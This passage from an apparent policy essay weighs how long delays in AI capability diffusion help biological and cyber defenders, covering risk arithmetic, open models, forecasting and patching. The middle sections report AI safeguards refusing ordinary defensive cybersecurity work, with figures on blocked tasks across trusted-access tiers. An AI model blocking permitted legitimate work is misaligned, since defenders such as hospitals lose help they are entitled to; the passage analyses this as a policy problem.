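| Protective equipment | Hospitals ran short for much of 2020 | Stockpiles bought while demand is normal |

A delay of four to seven months, as in cyber, is too short to complete most of this, but it can still help if people start early. Suppose a set of defences takes three years, and the chance of a catastrophic attack is 2% a year from the time attackers get the ability until the defences are ready. The chance of an attack before then is about 5.9% without a delay and about 4.9% with a six-month delay. A reduction of one percentage point matters a lot if the result could be a pandemic, but most of the risk remains.

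Biological defences also keep their value as models improve. A software fix repairs one flaw, and the next model may find others. A good mask protects against many airborne germs, including ones nobody has designed yet, and a factory that can switch quickly between vaccines is useful in any outbreak. Several short delays at successive levels of model ability can therefore add up to a long one, provided defensive work continues between them.

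Defenders may already have had more time than the cyber figures suggest. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help. If no open model has reached that level since, governments have had well over a year, and more delay would not have solved problems like the unfinished rules on DNA screening.

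### When safeguards slow the defenders

Safeguards that delay attackers can also delay defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Because of such blocking, Hugging Face turned to an open model to investigate its break-in.

Defenders who have to wait for open models get a new ability on the same day as attackers, so they gain nothing from the delay. They may also be at a disadvantage, because they have to protect every system, while an attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable. Strict safeguards with no exceptions for defenders would therefore waste much of the delay they create.

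Developers have responded with trusted access, which loosens the safeguards for vetted users. The Hacker News reports results for Anthropic's version on 50 cybersecurity tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked ordinary users at the first prompt on every task. They blocked 46 tasks in the lowest vetted tier and none in the middle tier. Users in the middle tier could complete 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

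The reply is convincing for a large security team that qualifies for the middle tier, but weaker for independent researchers, who can apply only for the lowest tier. Anthropic may have intended the 46 blocks, since the lowest tier doesn't cover authorised attacks on other people's systems, but defenders sometimes need to test an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. A small hospital or water company under attack may also have no approved account and no one who knows how to get one.

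Open models will remain useful to these defenders. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, accept that the model can also help people secure their systems. This is a good reason to let defenders use open models, but it doesn't undermine the case for safeguards on stronger closed ones. A defender with trusted access to a closed model can fix a flaw before anyone with an open model can find it.

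### Making the delay longer or better used

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Targeted restrictions can delay when an ability becomes widely available, and better forecasts can let defenders start preparing sooner. Forecasting gets less attention, but a warning three months earlier gives defenders as much extra time as extending the lag by three months. Better forecasts would have been useful in 2026, when even Z.ai didn't expect its model's hacking ability to grow so fast.

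Open developers can add some time too, as Z.ai did by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. The software industry normally allows 90 days to fix a newly discovered flaw before publishing it. If open developers waited that long after finding that a model had dangerous new abilities, defenders would get about two and a half months more than Z.ai gave them. Competition makes this unlikely unless governments require it or several developers agree to it.

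Using the delay better may be easier than lengthening it. If maintainers fix 90 flaws a month during a five-month lag, doubling that rate would fix as many extra flaws as another five months of delay. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and installing the fixes. The November figures suggest that open-source maintainers had not yet benefited much.

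One way to reduce maintainers' workload is to check AI findings before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that started with thousands of unchecked AI findings and ended with 99 checked reports, which six projects received privately. Cornelißen's scanning project also checks each finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. These efforts are small, and the checking takes time, but a few reliable reports are probably more useful to a volunteer than hundreds of doubtful ones. AI can also help write the fixes, but people still have to review them because they can introduce new flaws.

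Developers can also shorten the patch gap directly. Epoch AI recommends keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the main release faster. Xiao and colleagues favour preventing flaws, for example by rewriting critical software in programming languages that rule out common memory errors. Such rewrites would take years, so, like most biological defences, they benefit most from an early start.
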